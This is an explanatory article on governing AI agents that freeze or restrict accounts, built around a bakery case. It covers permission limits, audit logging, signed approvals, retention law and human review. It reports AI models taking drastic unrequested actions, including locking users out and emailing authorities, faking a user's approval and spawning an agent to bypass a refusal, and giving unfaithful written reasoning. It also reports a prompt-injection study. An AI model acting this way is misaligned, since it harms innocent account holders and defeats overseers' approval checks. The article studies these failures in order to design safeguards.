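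Related tests suggest that the check matters for institutions that handle many cases at low cost. The researcher hid instructions in material that agents read, presenting an unauthorised action as necessary to the task. Twelve low-cost models attempted the action 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for 15 top models. Individual models ranged from 0% for a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro to 100% for GPT-4o mini.

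The account an agent may restrict changes with every case, so the permission can't come from a fixed list, but it could come from the case record. If the bank's monitoring system opened a case on account 123, the agent can place a hold on that account only, for at most 24 hours. The check should also recognise repeated requests. Otherwise, an agent that retries after receiving no confirmation could start another 24 hours each time.

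Designers disagree about whether a language model should help write the limits. Mellafe Zuvic rules it out even for a first draft, because whatever misled the model into making a bad decision could also mislead it into writing a bad limit. Some of the systems that Shah and Kathrotia describe let a model draft rules or extract facts, but leave the final decision to ordinary software. A ban seems practical here, since an agent with three or four tools needs only about a page of rules.

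Approvals need the same protection. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which agents could act on a single approval several times by retrying a step, handing it to another agent or restarting after a crash, even though each attempt used a new single-use code. The solution was for the issuing system to keep a permanent count of the approval's uses. Without that count, a restarted agent could reuse an old approval to freeze an account again after a reviewer had lifted the freeze.

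None of these checks can establish whether the customer is guilty. If the agent has the right account but is wrong about what the customer did, the hold still goes through, and the limits on its length and scope determine how much damage it does.

### The bakery under these limits

In the bakery case, the agent froze the whole account without approval. If the three transfers had been stolen money, the freeze would have kept $9,600 from leaving. Instead it cost an innocent owner $1,150. By the cost rule, freezing was better than doing nothing if the probability that the money was stolen was above 1,150 / 10,750, or about 11%. If one in four accounts with this pattern belongs to a money mule, the freeze met that threshold, even though this owner was innocent.

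But the bank had a better option. Under the rules in the table, the agent could have placed a 24-hour hold on the $9,600 at 18:42 on Friday and asked the owner for documents, leaving the other $4,400 available for wages. If the hold cost the owner $50 and the chance of fraud was still one in four, it would beat the freeze as long as it stopped at least $6,300 of the $9,600, about two thirds. For that, the bank would need someone to read the case on Saturday and ask for a freeze if the owner had no good answer, though in this case the catering contracts provided one.

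### Do agents restrict people unasked?

Agents can also go beyond their job and take drastic measures that nobody asked for, such as locking people out of their accounts. The best-known example comes from Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on tests of the new model. When the model believed that its users were doing something seriously wrong, it would frequently take "very bold action". It locked users out of systems that it could access and sent mass emails to journalists and the police.

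The scenarios in these tests involved egregious wrongdoing, and the model had a command line and instructions that included phrases such as "take initiative" or "act boldly". A command line lets a program run almost any command its login permits, so the model could do far more than an agent with a few narrow tools. Anthropic saw similar but somewhat milder actions when the instructions were subtler.

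In the example Anthropic printed, the model sent an email rather than locking anyone out. It was working as an assistant at a simulated drug company when it found evidence that managers planned to hide serious side effects from regulators. A simulated employee had asked it a simple, loosely related question. Before the employee could intervene, the model emailed two US government offices and copied in a financial regulator and a news organisation. Its instructions had told it to follow its conscience even where that conflicted with routine procedures.

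Anthropic searched 414 test conversations per model for surprising, high-impact actions of any kind that nobody had directly prompted, but it didn't publish a separate rate for lock-outs. It found 58 such actions for Opus 4, or 14%, and between 36 and 45 for each of three other Claude models, so the behaviour wasn't unique to Opus 4. The testers wrote many of these scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so the figures don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use.

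VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior* reported considerable criticism of Anthropic over the finding. Anthropic considered such intervention "perhaps appropriate in principle" but said it can go wrong when the model has incomplete or misleading information. It advised users to be careful with instructions that invite bold action. This advice is hard for a bank to apply, because a fraud agent routinely reads evidence of apparent crime and its instructions are likely to encourage it to act.

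Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes newer, broader tests, with about 4,100 sessions for each model compared. A second AI model scored the sessions for behaviour such as leaking information to expose wrongdoing, contacting outsiders without permission, and acting without required human approval. The scoring model didn't score lock-outs separately. The new model was slightly more willing to get around approval steps than Claude Opus 5, another recent Anthropic model. It was also slightly less likely to probe the limits of its access for no reason, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that it is overeager to finish its tasks rather than trying to gain control.

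Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use the models. Fable 5.1 got around restrictions, or tried to, in fewer than one in 10,000 of the monitored responses. In one case, the software required the user's explicit approval for a deletion, and the model passed the check by making up a quotation from the user. In another, a second agent refused to post a code review without a direct order from the user, so Fable 5.1 started a new agent and gave it instructions written in the user's name. Another safeguard blocked that attempt. Anthropic gives a similar rate for Opus 5 and says that those attempts, too, aimed to complete the user's task.

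For account restrictions, this kind of overeagerness may be a bigger concern than moral outrage. An agent whose task is to close 200 fraud cases by morning has a reason to treat approval as an obstacle. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, an agent that produces 100,000 responses a day could act this way up to ten times a day. If the approval is text in the conversation, the agent can invent it, so a reviewer should approve a freeze through a separate system that the agent can't write to.

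### Should an agent act on its own judgement?

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents should sometimes be able to break rules. Nobody can write rules for every situation, so an agent that always obeys will sometimes obey when it shouldn't. Software also processes far more information than people can inspect, which means an agent may be the only one to detect some wrongdoing. The paper gives the example of a website's consent tool that detects the company collecting data from visitors who had refused.

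In fraud cases, waiting can also do harm. Money can leave an account within minutes, and an agent that doesn't stop it because no rule covers the case has failed the victim. Agents often miss necessary actions in other work too. On one coding benchmark that Shah and Kathrotia cite, agents left required steps undone more often than they did something forbidden.

The strongest reason for restraint is that the agent often lacks relevant facts and has no sign that they are missing, as with the bakery's catering contracts. A person with incomplete information can phone someone, but an agent with a few look-up tools may have no way to find out more. Anyone who learns that an agent acts against apparent wrongdoers can also plant evidence to make it act against a rival. And when thousands of institutions use the same model, they may all make the same mistake.

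Slavkovik and colleagues accept much of this. They want agents to report only through authorised channels, with checks on the evidence and protection against false reports. A report would normally go first to the organisation's own compliance staff, but could go to an independent auditor or a regulator if the matter was urgent. They also say the law has not yet settled who is liable when an agent wrongly reports someone.

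Their proposal covers reports about the organisation that makes or runs the agent. They treat disclosures about users separately, as exceptions to confidentiality, partly to avoid "random snitching". In the bakery case, the agent could tell the bank's compliance team that the bank was freezing accounts without good evidence, but it would gain no new power over the bakery's owner.

The cost rule also gives an agent much more freedom to report a problem internally than to restrict an account. If a mistaken internal report wastes $5 of staff time, a report is worth sending when it has more than about a 0.2% chance of preventing a $2,700 loss. An agent that notices something outside its task should therefore be free to flag it to a named team. A lock-out or an email to a newspaper can do thousands of dollars of harm to an innocent person, and in most cases the agent could place a short hold or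 ask a person instead. The case for letting the agent go further is strongest when minutes matter and nobody is on duty, but an institution can largely avoid that situation by having someone on call.

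## What has to be logged?

When the bakery's owner complains, someone at the bank has to find out why the agent froze the account. A language model keeps nothing from a task unless the surrounding software stores it, so that person depends on the audit log, the record of the agent's inputs, decisions and actions.

The reviewer needs enough detail to decide whether the freeze was justified and to undo exactly what the agent imposed. The owner needs a more specific reason than "suspicious activity" to dispute the freeze. If the reason given is "three transfers totalling $9,600 with no known explanation", the owner knows to send the catering contracts. If the case reaches court, a judge may have to work out whether the bank's policy, the vendor's software or a member of staff caused the mistake.

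### A sample record

For the bakery freeze, a useful record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence seen | Three incoming transfers, $9,600 in total; 12 months of transactions; identity records. Copies as of Friday 18:40 |
| Evidence unavailable | Contracts and invoices (the agent has no tool for these) |
| Rule applied | Money-mule policy, version 12: unusual payments with no known explanation |
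| Software | Agent release 2.4; language model version; prompt version 31 |
| Agent's decision | Freeze |
| Tool call | Freeze account; account number; amount: all; end time: none |
| Time | Sent Friday 18:42:07; banking system confirmed 18:42:08 |
| Authority relied on | Standing permission from the head of fraud: freezes need no approval |
| Approver | None; not required |
| Notice sent | Friday 18:45, in the app, without reasons |
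| Later changes | Tuesday 10:00: reviewer 58 lifted the freeze after reading the catering contracts |

The reviewer can see without questioning anyone that the evidence concerns $9,600 but the tool call covers the whole account, and that the agent had no way to look for contracts. The owner could use the mismatch to argue for the immediate release of the other $4,400. A court would probably look most closely at the authority line, because it shows that a manager had allowed the agent to freeze accounts without approval. If the bank had required approval and the agent had bypassed it, the vendor's software would deserve more attention.

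The version numbers help the bank find other customers affected by the same error. If prompt version 31 (the model's standing instructions) turns out to treat wedding deposits as mule payments, the bank can search for every account the agent froze under it. "None; not required" is better than an empty field, which could mean that nobody approved the freeze or that the software failed to record the approval.

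### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates three ideas that people often confuse. Accountability is the ability to determine whether a system followed policy and who was responsible if it didn't. A system is auditable if it produces and preserves enough trustworthy evidence to make that possible. Auditing is reconstructing events from that evidence. A reviewer who reads the bakery record on Tuesday is auditing, but even a very good auditor can't recover what the system never stored.

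According to the paper, a sound audit must establish what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible, using evidence that nobody could have altered unnoticed. A log that records only successful calls can easily lose the context. For example, if the agent first tried to freeze the owner's personal account too, was refused, and then froze only the business account, the log would omit the refused attempt.

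A missing field can also make a rule impossible to check. For example, if every freeze needs prior approval but the log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell whether any freeze complied, no matter how many entries the log contains.

Keeping such records takes little computing time. Nian and colleagues tested Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

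Aegis recorded which agent made each call, but not the full chain of people and agents that had passed the task along. The researchers relied on their own tools and didn't fully audit a working system. The tests are good evidence that detailed logging is practical, but weaker evidence that an auditor could use the logs to settle a real dispute.

### How chained hashes expose tampering

A bank that faces a claim has a motive to alter its records in its own favor. If the log is an ordinary database table, an employee with access could add an approver to the bakery entry without leaving a trace.

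Chained hashes make such a change visible. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same code, a small change gives a completely different one, and in practice nobody can find two texts that share a code. With invented and much shortened hashes, the chain works like this:

1. The logging software calculates the hash of the freeze entry, 7f3a.
2. It copies 7f3a into the next entry, which records the notice to the owner, and hashes that whole entry. The result is c21e.
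3. Tuesday's entry, in which the reviewer lifts the freeze, contains c21e and has the hash 90bd.
4. On Wednesday an employee adds an approver to the freeze entry. When an auditor recalculates its hash, the result is 15d8, which doesn't match the 7f3a in the next entry.

An employee who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash too. To prevent this, the software can sign each entry with a private key, a secret number that the employee doesn't have. Only the holder of the private key can make a signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check. The bank can also send the latest hash to an outside timestamping service every hour, so that a rewritten log won't match the outside copy.

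Nian and colleagues grade logs from 0 (no protection) to 3 (signatures that an outsider can verify). Only two of the earlier approaches they surveyed had any protection that reveals tampering.

An intact hash chain can't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software recorded everything. If the agent froze an account through a connection that bypassed the logger, the freeze would be missing from the log, but the chain would still be intact. Someone could also delete the newest entries before the next hash was sent to the outside service.

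The bank can find some of these gaps by comparing the agent's log with a second source. The banking system has its own list of frozen accounts, so the bank can check every night that each account on the list has an entry in the log. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, recommends a similar comparison with brokers' records.

### Who authorised the action?

Signatures can also show who authorised an action. This matters because an agent can invent an approval, as Fable 5.1 did.

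*Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) proposes a record called an Accountability Proof Block for when an agent has halted and a person must decide whether it can resume. The software supplies the evidence, including the time, the cause of the halt and a hash of what the agent had done. The person adds a decision, the reasons for it and its scope, then signs both parts together with a private key. The software can't make that signature, which becomes invalid if the person later alters the evidence. A bank could adapt the format so that a reviewer signs the evidence against the bakery along with the approval to freeze its account.

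Fernandez created 200 signed blocks and attacked each in nine ways, such as changing the time, substituting another person's name or reusing an old approval. The checking software detected all 1,800 attempts. In a version that needs two signatures, it also rejected all 2,000 attempts by an attacker with only one key.

However, scripts stood in for people in these tests. In a separate experiment with the default settings, the scripts approved all 1,800 of the agent's requests to resume. Every signature was valid, though no person had considered any of the cases. A hurried reviewer who approves every freeze, or a thief with a reviewer's key, would also leave valid signatures.

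*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a design in which a person signs the agent's permission in advance. The signed mandate lists the tools the agent may use, the limits on each argument, the period of validity and the person or organisation the agent acts for. It also specifies whether each action can go ahead automatically, needs confirmation or is forbidden. Like ScopeGate, Mandato checks every tool call before it takes effect, but it also logs every call, whether permitted or refused, along with the version of the mandate it applied. Corrections go into new entries, so the original stays unchanged.

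For the bakery, a mandate would identify the manager who let the agent freeze accounts without approval. That manager's identity may matter more than who handled this case, because the same permission covered every other account the agent froze. Racioppi has not finished building the system and has published a test plan but no results. One target is that every call appears in the log even when parts of the system fail. Racioppi admits that an operator could suppress entries before the next outside timestamp.

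Two other designs address weak points in the approval itself. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes software that stores the exact tool call until a person approves it, then runs the stored version. If a reviewer approves a hold on $9,600, the agent can't change it to a freeze on $14,000. *aiAuthZ* (2026) attaches a code to each incoming message to identify the human sender, which blocks some impersonation attempts that a check on the action alone would miss. The design can't stop a series of permitted calls from adding up to a result nobody wanted.

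### Does the agent's written reasoning explain the freeze?

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, and the log can include it. But that text may not describe what produced the decision. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) cites research in which agents' plans and reasons for using tools were plausible after-the-fact justifications that may not have caused the outcome.

One way to test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what drove the answer, is to put a hint in a question and see whether a model that uses the hint mentions it. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned the hint in only 1–20% of cases, according to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026). That paper also cites *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which scored 12 openly available models on faithfulness. The scores ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%,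 and a model's training method predicted its score better than its size did. Other researchers found that training which rewards only correct answers can lower faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without reducing accuracy. So a bank can't assume that a more accurate agent explains its decisions more faithfully. The newest models may score differently, but the spread is wide enough that a bank would need to test the one it uses.

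*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) looks for the point where agents' actions stop following their reasoning. It uses a poker simulator because software can calculate a reference move for every decision. The agents nearly always did what they said they would do. Their actions differed from their stated decisions in 0.7% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner.

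The larger problem came earlier, between the reasoning and the stated decision. In about a third of the Haiku errors that Wang could interpret, the agent estimated the facts correctly and stated a rule, then reached a conclusion that contradicted it. When Haiku misapplied its own rule, it erred on the cautious side 99.5% of the time. In a fraud case, the cautious mistake might well be an unnecessary freeze, though results from poker can't establish that.

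In Wang's results, software that had to extract the decision from free text reported mismatches of 22–26%, mostly because it had misread the text. The sample record therefore has a separate field for the agent's decision.

The bank should still keep the written reasoning, since it can reveal a false premise. To find out what caused the freeze, though, it's better to rerun the agent on the stored evidence, changing one item at a time. Suppose the agent freezes the bakery's account in 95 of 100 reruns without the catering contracts, but in only five of 100 with them. The missing contracts then explain the freeze better than the agent's paragraph about mule activity.

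*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a rerun on live data does not test the original decision, because the data may have changed. The sample record therefore refers to copies of the evidence as it stood on Friday. For a rerun, the bank also needs the original model version, which the developer may have withdrawn.

An institution with thousands of restrictions could use a second AI agent to help audit them. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* recommends giving this agent read-only access and building it on a different family of models from the first, because agents built on the same family may miss the same errors. The second agent should sort cases and draft findings from the stored records, and a person should sign off on the results.

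### How long must institutions keep records?

The EU's AI Act will require logging for systems it classes as high-risk, starting on 2 December 2027 at the earliest. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 19 requires providers, the companies that supply the systems, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers (European Commission, *Article 26*). Other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, can change the period.

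Article 12 describes what logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring how a system works, but lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't mention who approved a freeze or the notice to the account holder. A draft European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on which events to log and how to store and protect the records. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that neither this draft nor its international counterpart was final in June 2026.

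Banks covered by EU rules on internal governance must keep the AI Act logs with the documents that financial services law already requires. Money-laundering rules generally require records to be kept for longer than six months. In the United States, a bank must keep a suspicious activity report and its supporting documents for five years after filing. In the EU and UK, the basic period for customer and transaction records is also five years, usually counted from the end of the customer relationship. These rules predate AI agents, but an agent's log probably counts as a supporting document when the bank relies on it for a report.

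Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires deployers to keep records for at least three years after an automated system materially influences an important decision, such as whether someone can access a financial service or public benefit. From 1 January 2027, developers must keep compliance records for three years after creating them.

The Colorado law requires only records "reasonably necessary" to show compliance, such as version numbers and change logs, which may not include a copy of the evidence in each case. The law also excludes fraud prevention, money-laundering controls and content moderation, so it probably doesn't cover the bakery freeze or most social media bans.

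Keeping records for six months can be too short for a dispute. Australia's Fair Work Commission ruled on Umair Ayyub's case about nine months after Uber sent the final notice, and the Dutch fine against Uber concerned events four to eight years earlier. Once an account holder complains, the institution should stop automatic deletion of the relevant records until the dispute is over.

### Privacy, trade secrets and secrecy

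A complete log can conflict with data minimisation, the rule in EU and UK data protection law that organisations should hold only the personal data they need. The bakery's agent read a year of transactions, which included the names of employees, suppliers and couples planning weddings. Copying these records into the log gives thieves a second place to steal them from. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but don't work out a solution.

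Racioppi's design replaces sensitive values in the log with their hashes. If the bank later produces the original value, anyone can check whether it matches. But a hash can't restore an original that the bank has deleted, and it may not hide the value. There are only 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers, so a computer can hash them all and find the match within minutes. Adding a secret random value before hashing prevents this. For transaction records the bank must keep anyway, the log can contain a reference and a hash instead of another copy.

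Trade secrets are another obstacle to disclosure, because the vendor may not want customers to see its prompts or fraud thresholds. Colorado's law lets a deployer withhold trade secrets from a consumer, but the deployer must say it is doing so. A reviewer or court may need to see more than the customer does.

The bank may not have this information either. It holds the tool call, but the vendor may hold the prompt, and the model developer may know exactly which model version ran. The AI Act's six-month retention duties cover only the logs each company controls. The bank's contract should therefore require the vendor to preserve its part of the record and hand it over in a dispute.

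The secrecy rules about suspicion are stricter, since the bank may have to hide even the existence of a suspicious activity report. The bank can keep any reference to a report in a separate part of the log that only authorised staff can open. The customer's copy also has to look the same whether or not a report exists. If the bank printed "withheld" only when it had filed a report, the customer would know from that word that there was one.

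## Who can override a restriction, and does human review work?

An override is a decision by an authorised person or body to stop an agent, change or lift a restriction it imposed, or undo the restriction's wider effects. Someone who can do one of these often can't do the others.

Stopping the agent prevents new restrictions but leaves existing freezes in place, because the banking system stores them. To stop the agent, the bank can withdraw its login or disconnect its freeze tool, and it also has to cancel any tool calls waiting to run. If the bakery's bank had switched off its agent at 18:43 on Friday, a minute after the freeze, the owner would still have had no money for Monday's wages.

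Lifting the restriction restores one account holder's access. But if the agent keeps running and sees the same three transfers the next night, it may freeze the account again. The software that checks the agent's tool calls therefore needs a record of the reviewer's decision, so it can block a second freeze based on the same evidence.

Undoing a restriction's effects is usually the hardest part of overriding it. The bank may also have restricted the owner's linked accounts, entered the owner in a shared fraud database that other banks consult, and filed a suspicious activity report. Lifting the freeze changes none of these. The bank can't take back a report it has sent, though it may be able to send a correction. It also has to correct its own records. If the case stays marked as fraud, the bank may later use it as training data and end up with a model that treats wedding deposits as a sign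 of a money mule.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, warns in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) that overriding or remedying an agent's unauthorised actions "can be difficult or impossible for humans". An account freeze is easier to reverse than a payment to a stranger, provided that someone with the power to lift it learns of the mistake.

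### Who holds the power

A typical institution divides the powers roughly like this:

| Who | Stop the agent | Lift the restriction | Undo the wider effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line support | No | Rarely | No, but can pass on a request |
| Specialist reviewer | No | Yes, on assigned cases | Some, such as holds on linked accounts |
| Senior officer, such as the head of fraud | Yes | Yes, including many accounts at once | Yes inside the institution; can ask others to correct their records |
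| Outside dispute body | No | Some can order it, others only recommend it | Depends on its powers |
| Court | Can order it | Can order it | Can order it, but slowly |

The account holder almost always starts with front-line support, whose employees can often see that an account is frozen but must rely on another team to lift the freeze. There are good reasons for this. Thieves also call support about frozen accounts, and some are very convincing. Every extra employee who can release money is another person criminals can trick or bribe. A support worker who could see the whole file might also reveal a suspicious activity report. But this arrangement means the customer can only talk to people who can't lift the freeze.

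A chatbot without the necessary powers has the same problem. SmarterArticles reports that Jasmine Ault, the Toronto woman who lost three accounts, could reach only Meta's AI chatbots, which couldn't resolve her case. Other users told the Oversight Board, a panel Meta created to review its moderation decisions, that they had opened new accounts just to buy Meta Verified, a subscription that includes round-the-clock support (*Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, 2026). They said they still got no meaningful help, and some said Meta then disabled the new accounts too, because it forbids banned users from opening another. Nobody has checked each story, but more than 750 people sent valid comments, and many described similar problems.

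Levi Beers complained to the Oversight Board that Meta had permanently disabled his account without giving him a case number. He argued that without one, neither Meta's support staff nor an outside body could reliably find the decision. This would be easy to fix, since an institution with a proper audit log already has an identifier for every restriction.

Someone at Meta can restore accounts. Joe Thomas regained his business pages soon after a senator's office took up the matter, and Athenia Rodney got her accounts back after the New York Times intervened. Their cases suggest that the ordinary support channels didn't lead to people who could help.

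Meta's cross-check programme can require human review before a severe restriction takes effect on some prominent accounts. A small business such as a bakery is unlikely to be included. After Meta wrongly restricted the No Kings protest coalition, the Oversight Board (2026) said it was unclear why the coalition's accounts weren't in the programme. It also said that Meta should have escalated the mistaken fraud action against President Lula's advertising accounts to an internal team of experts.

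An institution could let support staff release money unrelated to the alert, under the same limits as the exemption for wages and rent, without giving them the power to lift every freeze. Staff could also attach documents to the case and mark it as urgent, which would start a deadline for a reviewer to respond.

### The bakery from Friday to Tuesday

The bakery's owner sees the notice in the app and rings the bank at 19:10 on Friday. The employee who answers can see the freeze but not the reason for it, and sends a request to the fraud team. That team works from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays and takes cases in order of arrival.

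The owner calls again on Monday morning, and another employee suggests sending anything that might explain recent payments. The owner sends the catering contracts at 11:30, but the request stays in the queue all day and the wages go unpaid. A reviewer first opens the case at 9:40 on Tuesday, reads the contracts and lifts the freeze at 10:00.

The freeze lasted 87 hours and 18 minutes. For the first 62 hours and 18 minutes, nobody on the fraud team was at work. The case then spent another 24 hours and 40 minutes in the queue, including Monday night, before a review that took 20 minutes.

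The table compares some changes the bank could have made, each on its own. Where a reviewer opens the case before the contracts arrive, we assume the owner needs half an hour to send them.

| Change | Result | Time frozen |
|---|---|---|
| A specific reason in Friday's notice | Contracts arrive on Friday, but nobody reads them until Tuesday | 87 hours |
| Accounts that pay wages go to the front of the queue | Freeze lifted on Monday at 9:50 | 63 hours |
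| A reviewer starts on the case at 9:00 on Saturday | Freeze lifted on Saturday at 9:50 | 15 hours |
| Support can release money unrelated to the alert | $4,400 available on Friday at 19:10 | 28 minutes for the $4,400; 87 hours for the rest |

A better notice would have helped only if the review had also been quicker, because the contracts arrived a day before anyone opened the case. An AI assistant that halved the reading time would have saved ten minutes. A weekend reviewer would have helped the account as a whole the most, but letting support release the $4,400 would have solved the wage problem on the first call.

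### Outside dispute bodies

If the institution refuses to lift a restriction, the account holder may be able to turn to an outside body. In the EU, social media users can take a dispute to an independent body certified under the Digital Services Act. One of these, the Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe, is free for users and charges the platforms a fee for each case, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*.

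Appeals Centre Europe began to accept disputes over suspended accounts in mid-2025, and they soon became its largest category. By the end of March 2026, users had sent it more than 14,000 of these disputes, of which more than 5,000 fell within its scope. Its *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026 says that platforms supplied the material the centre needed in fewer than 150 of those, so it could examine less than 3% of the eligible suspensions. Meta accounted for over 4,600 of the eligible disputes and supplied material in fewer than 100.

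To review a suspension, the centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Some platforms reply that they can't find it, or send only the text of the user's profile. Others argue that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside the law, which the centre says is wrong. Part of the problem may be that many suspensions aren't based on a single post. An account suspended for suspicious logins, for example, may never have posted anything forbidden.

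If nothing arrives within 30 days, the centre may make a default decision in the user's favour without anyone having examined the case. It made 7,378 default decisions in the year, 72% of all its decisions. Roughly 2,300 of these were in disputes about individual posts, which leaves about 5,000 on suspended accounts.

A default decision doesn't oblige the platform to restore the account, because none of the centre's decisions are binding, though the law requires platforms to engage with the process in good faith. A platform also has little reason to act on a decision that contains no finding about what the user did. The centre doesn't receive consistent information on what platforms do afterwards, so nobody can say how many of the roughly 5,000 users got their accounts back.

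In the suspension disputes it could examine, the centre disagreed with the platform 35% of the time, compared with 59% across all the disputes it examined. The lower figure is weak evidence that platforms are more careful with suspensions, because there were few cases and the platforms determined which ones the centre could see. If platforms found it easier to supply material when the violation was obvious, 35% would be too low an estimate for suspension disputes overall.

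The process can work when a platform cooperates. In one case, TikTok suspended a Romanian user for hate speech. The centre read the post, found that it didn't degrade anyone from a protected group, and recommended that TikTok restore the post and remove the penalty. TikTok said it had done so. But the centre takes 65 days on average to reach a decision, which is too slow for someone whose income depends on the account. It also doesn't accept disputes about hacked accounts or child abuse material, so a European in Athenia Rodney's position couldn't use it.

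### The Oversight Board's first account ban

On 4 June 2026 the Oversight Board issued its first decision on a permanent account ban, in a case referred by Meta. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers and had twice posted a picture of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta's systems didn't deal with the threats when they appeared. The journalist had to complain to Meta employees she knew, and Meta banned the account only after a second internal review. It also disabled other accounts linked to the same user, two of which had targeted her.

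The Board upheld the ban because the threats were severe and credible, but it was much more critical of how Meta handles bans in general. Meta had restricted this account ten times, but each time it only stopped the user from broadcasting live. Instagram had no penalty between that and a permanent ban. The Board suggested a temporary suspension, or a read-only period in which the user can see the account but not post. Meta had also published inconsistent rules, stating on one page that a 30-day restriction could follow five violations and on another that it could follow ten.

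The Board said it was not effective to run an appealed decision "through the same automated process, expecting different results". It said users should be able to explain in writing why the ban is wrong, and companies should prioritise human review in edge cases, especially where a single violation can end an account. This would not guarantee human review of every appeal, and it leaves open who decides what counts as an edge case. If the software that imposed the ban also decides this, it may classify the mistakes it was most confident about as routine.

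Because the case was a pilot, the Board offered industry-wide principles instead of formal recommendations. That weakens the decision, because Meta has to respond to formal recommendations within 60 days, even though it doesn't have to follow them. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reports that Meta welcomed the ruling, pointed out that the Board had upheld the ban, and promised an update after reviewing the proposals. At the time of the decision, the Board's charter didn't let users appeal their own account bans to it.

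The Board announced another ban case on 2 December, also referred by Meta. *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) describes an Instagram account with a racial slur in its name and leaders of a Romanian fascist movement in its profile picture. Two users reported it, and a human reviewer found the violation that led to the ban. The Board will consider how much a company can infer from a profile alone, a question that applies to human reviewers as much as to software.

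### Do reviewers catch the agent's mistakes?

A reviewer who reads an agent's conclusion may accept it without thinking critically, a tendency called automation bias. This bias can lead people to miss a problem that an automated system didn't flag, or to follow the system when it is wrong, as when a reviewer approves an unjustified freeze.

The reviewer's incentives can make this worse. If a reviewer lifts a freeze and the money turns out to be stolen, the bank will want to know why the reviewer lifted it. If the reviewer leaves an innocent customer's account frozen, the customer suffers most of the harm and the bank may never find out. Agreeing with the agent is therefore usually safer for the reviewer, as well as quicker.

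Some of the clearest experiments come from medicine, where researchers can compare each decision with a known answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

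Training in how AI works may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of AI training, diagnosed six written cases. One group could consult correct advice from a language model, while the other group's advice contained errors in three cases. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 73%. The trial was small and had no group without AI advice, so it measures the harm from bad advice only in comparison with good advice.

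The closest experiment to banking is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. About 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Those who saw recommendations from a system that discriminated were as likely to follow them as those who saw recommendations from a system designed to be fair. Relying on these reviewers to filter out discrimination would have given a bank very little protection.

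Other studies are more encouraging. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, but it doesn't show that human review works, because a reviewer who defers to a mistaken agent as readily as to a mistaken colleague will still approve the wrong freeze.

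In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied real decisions at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had caused the software to show some wrong risk scores. Staff didn't know about the fault, but they were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong. They had heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they could compare the score with other information.

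That may explain much of the difference between the studies. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI to begin with, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A bank reviewer has an obvious advantage over the agent after ringing the bakery to ask about the transfers, but not after reading only the agent's summary.

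The bank can show the reviewer the raw evidence and ask for a provisional decision before revealing the agent's conclusion. It can also require the reviewer to look at the customer's explanation, which the agent may never have had. Both steps take longer than clicking "approve", so a bank that sets a target of three minutes per case will probably get a weaker review.

### Can a human reviewer make a bad system look acceptable?

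The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks that requiring human review can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people can't reliably do what these policies expect, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong, so the policies give a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a flawed system and defend it by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that person can take the blame, although the agency chose the system and the vendor built it.

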